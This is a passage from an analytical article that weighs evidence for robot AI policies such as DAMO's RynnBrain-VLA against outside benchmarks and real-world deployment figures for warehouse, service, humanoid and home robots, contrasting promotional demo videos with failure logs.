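The rankings also differed greatly from robot to robot. Nguyen and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, and got 0.24. Their wording suggests that they calculated this across the four robots. If so, the agreement is no better than chance, because four random rankings would score 0.25 on average.

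This matters for DAMO's claim that RynnBrain-VLA beat π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. GR00T N1.7 did better than π0.5 in DAMO's July trials, but π0.5 did better on two of the three kinds of arm in RoboColosseum. If a change of robot and task can reverse the order of those two, it could also shrink or widen RynnBrain-VLA's lead over both, and trials in one laboratory can't show which.

On the Unitree G1 humanoid, no policy completed any of the five tasks, and average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. In DAMO's trials on the same model, RynnBrain-VLA successfully pulled a chair in 18 of 20 attempts. The tasks, hands and training recordings were different, so the two results don't contradict each other. But someone who had seen only the chair task would greatly overestimate what humanoids can do.

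π0.5 is also the nearest thing here to a demonstration that outside testing has borne out. Its developer, Physical Intelligence, presented it as a policy that could work in homes it had never been in. Outsiders have now run it on several robots and found it to be among the best available after 100 demonstrations of a task. That confirms that the model is real and useful. The Open Track results don't confirm that it can walk into a strange home and get things done reliably.

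RoboArena's original comparison took place before RynnBrain existed, and RoboColosseum's headline results include no RynnBrain model. An outside group could build a policy from the RynnBrain weights and enter that, but it would need DAMO's help to enter DAMO's own RynnBrain-VLA.

DAMO could presumably enter RynnBrain-VLA in RoboColosseum without publishing the weights, because RoboColosseum lets a policy run on a remote server. Nguyen and colleagues have also promised 10,000 hours of free testing to academic laboratories and partners. The Fine-tune Track would suit RynnBrain-VLA, which was designed for further training on recordings of a particular robot. A strong result there would be better evidence of what the policy can do than another set of videos.

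### Robots at work in late 2026

Days or months of ordinary use can provide evidence that a short test can't, because rare problems have time to show up and customers have little reason to choose conditions that make the robot look good.

The best numbers come from warehouses. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reports that the fleet now handles about 800,000 cases a week at customers' sites. That is around 79 a minute, more than the 60 attempts DAMO gave each policy in its main July trials. The count is Boston Dynamics' own, and it doesn't show how often the robots needed help. Even one intervention per thousand cases would mean 800 a week. Still, robots that needed constant help are unlikely to have unloaded 50 million boxes.

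Stretch's record is strong evidence that its successes were not cherry-picked, but it covers only one narrow job, unloading boxes, so it is weak evidence of broader ability. It gives no reason to think that a robot could sort fruit.

Service robots in public places do more varied work, but their numbers are harder to interpret. AgiBot's six robots completed 1,730 tasks during their day in the store. Of these, 683 were greetings to customers, which don't require a robot to pick anything up. The other 1,047, about seven per robot per hour, included 369 retrievals and deliveries and 147 coffees. TechSpot doesn't say how many tasks failed, and it notes that the report of the event doesn't specify whether the robots needed charging breaks, maintenance or human assistance.

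In November 2026, seven AlphaBot robots from the Shenzhen company Ai² Robotics served drinks to journalists at a summit of the Asia-Pacific trade group APEC. People's Daily Online's *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots* (2026) states that the robots operated reliably for seven consecutive days. The claim comes from a photo caption, which doesn't mention how many drinks the robots served or whether staff helped.

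Humanoids in regular work are still fairly rare. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in the previous year. Zhou put the number actually working in the low thousands and said most of the others were for entertainment. Sales figures are therefore not much better than videos as evidence that robots are useful.

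The evidence from homes is the weakest, and none of the reports cited here describes a home robot working unattended for even a day. NEO is on sale, but it uses a human operator. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes hands with touch sensing and force control, which a robot needs to handle a tomato or a damp milk carton, but writes that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can do everyday chores. Voxel, a home robot planned by the New York startup Tuesday Labs, is due in 2028 or later and still needs a major redesign, according to *Media Monitor*.

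RynnBrain has no record of household use, which isn't unusual for this kind of system. Viewers therefore can't fill the gaps in DAMO's videos by assuming that robots like these already work in homes.

### Proof that it worked once, or advertising

Roboticists tend to treat a demonstration as proof that something is possible. Dang and colleagues treat their picture sequence this way and present it as evidence that the planner and the policy are "effectively integrated". One success is enough for a claim of that kind, because it shows that a policy can follow a plan full of coordinates through several steps, which a sceptic could previously have doubted.

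Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, argues that people deciding whether to buy robots should ask for the exception log rather than the highlight reel. The log would show how often the robot stops, what it does then, and who notices. Neely, who advises companies on technology governance, considers AgiBot's livestream more useful than most demonstrations because it included the failures. He contrasts it with an eight-hour factory shift in which two of Xiaomi's humanoids sorted parts with no reported malfunctions, but Xiaomi declined to say how many parts they sorted.

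Neither of them is writing about RynnBrain's launch videos. The builders' view fits the picture sequence in the technical report better than it fits those videos. The report names both models in the sequence, so the sequence is evidence that RynnBrain-Plan and RynnBrain-VLA completed a job together. The fruit video that Jungco describes shows only that some robot put fruit into a basket, which robots could do long before RynnBrain.

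The buyers' view fits the launch videos better. DAMO published them to promote a new product, without the numbers a customer would need. There is no evidence that DAMO faked anything, but a customer would learn more from the July table of successes and failures than from the videos.
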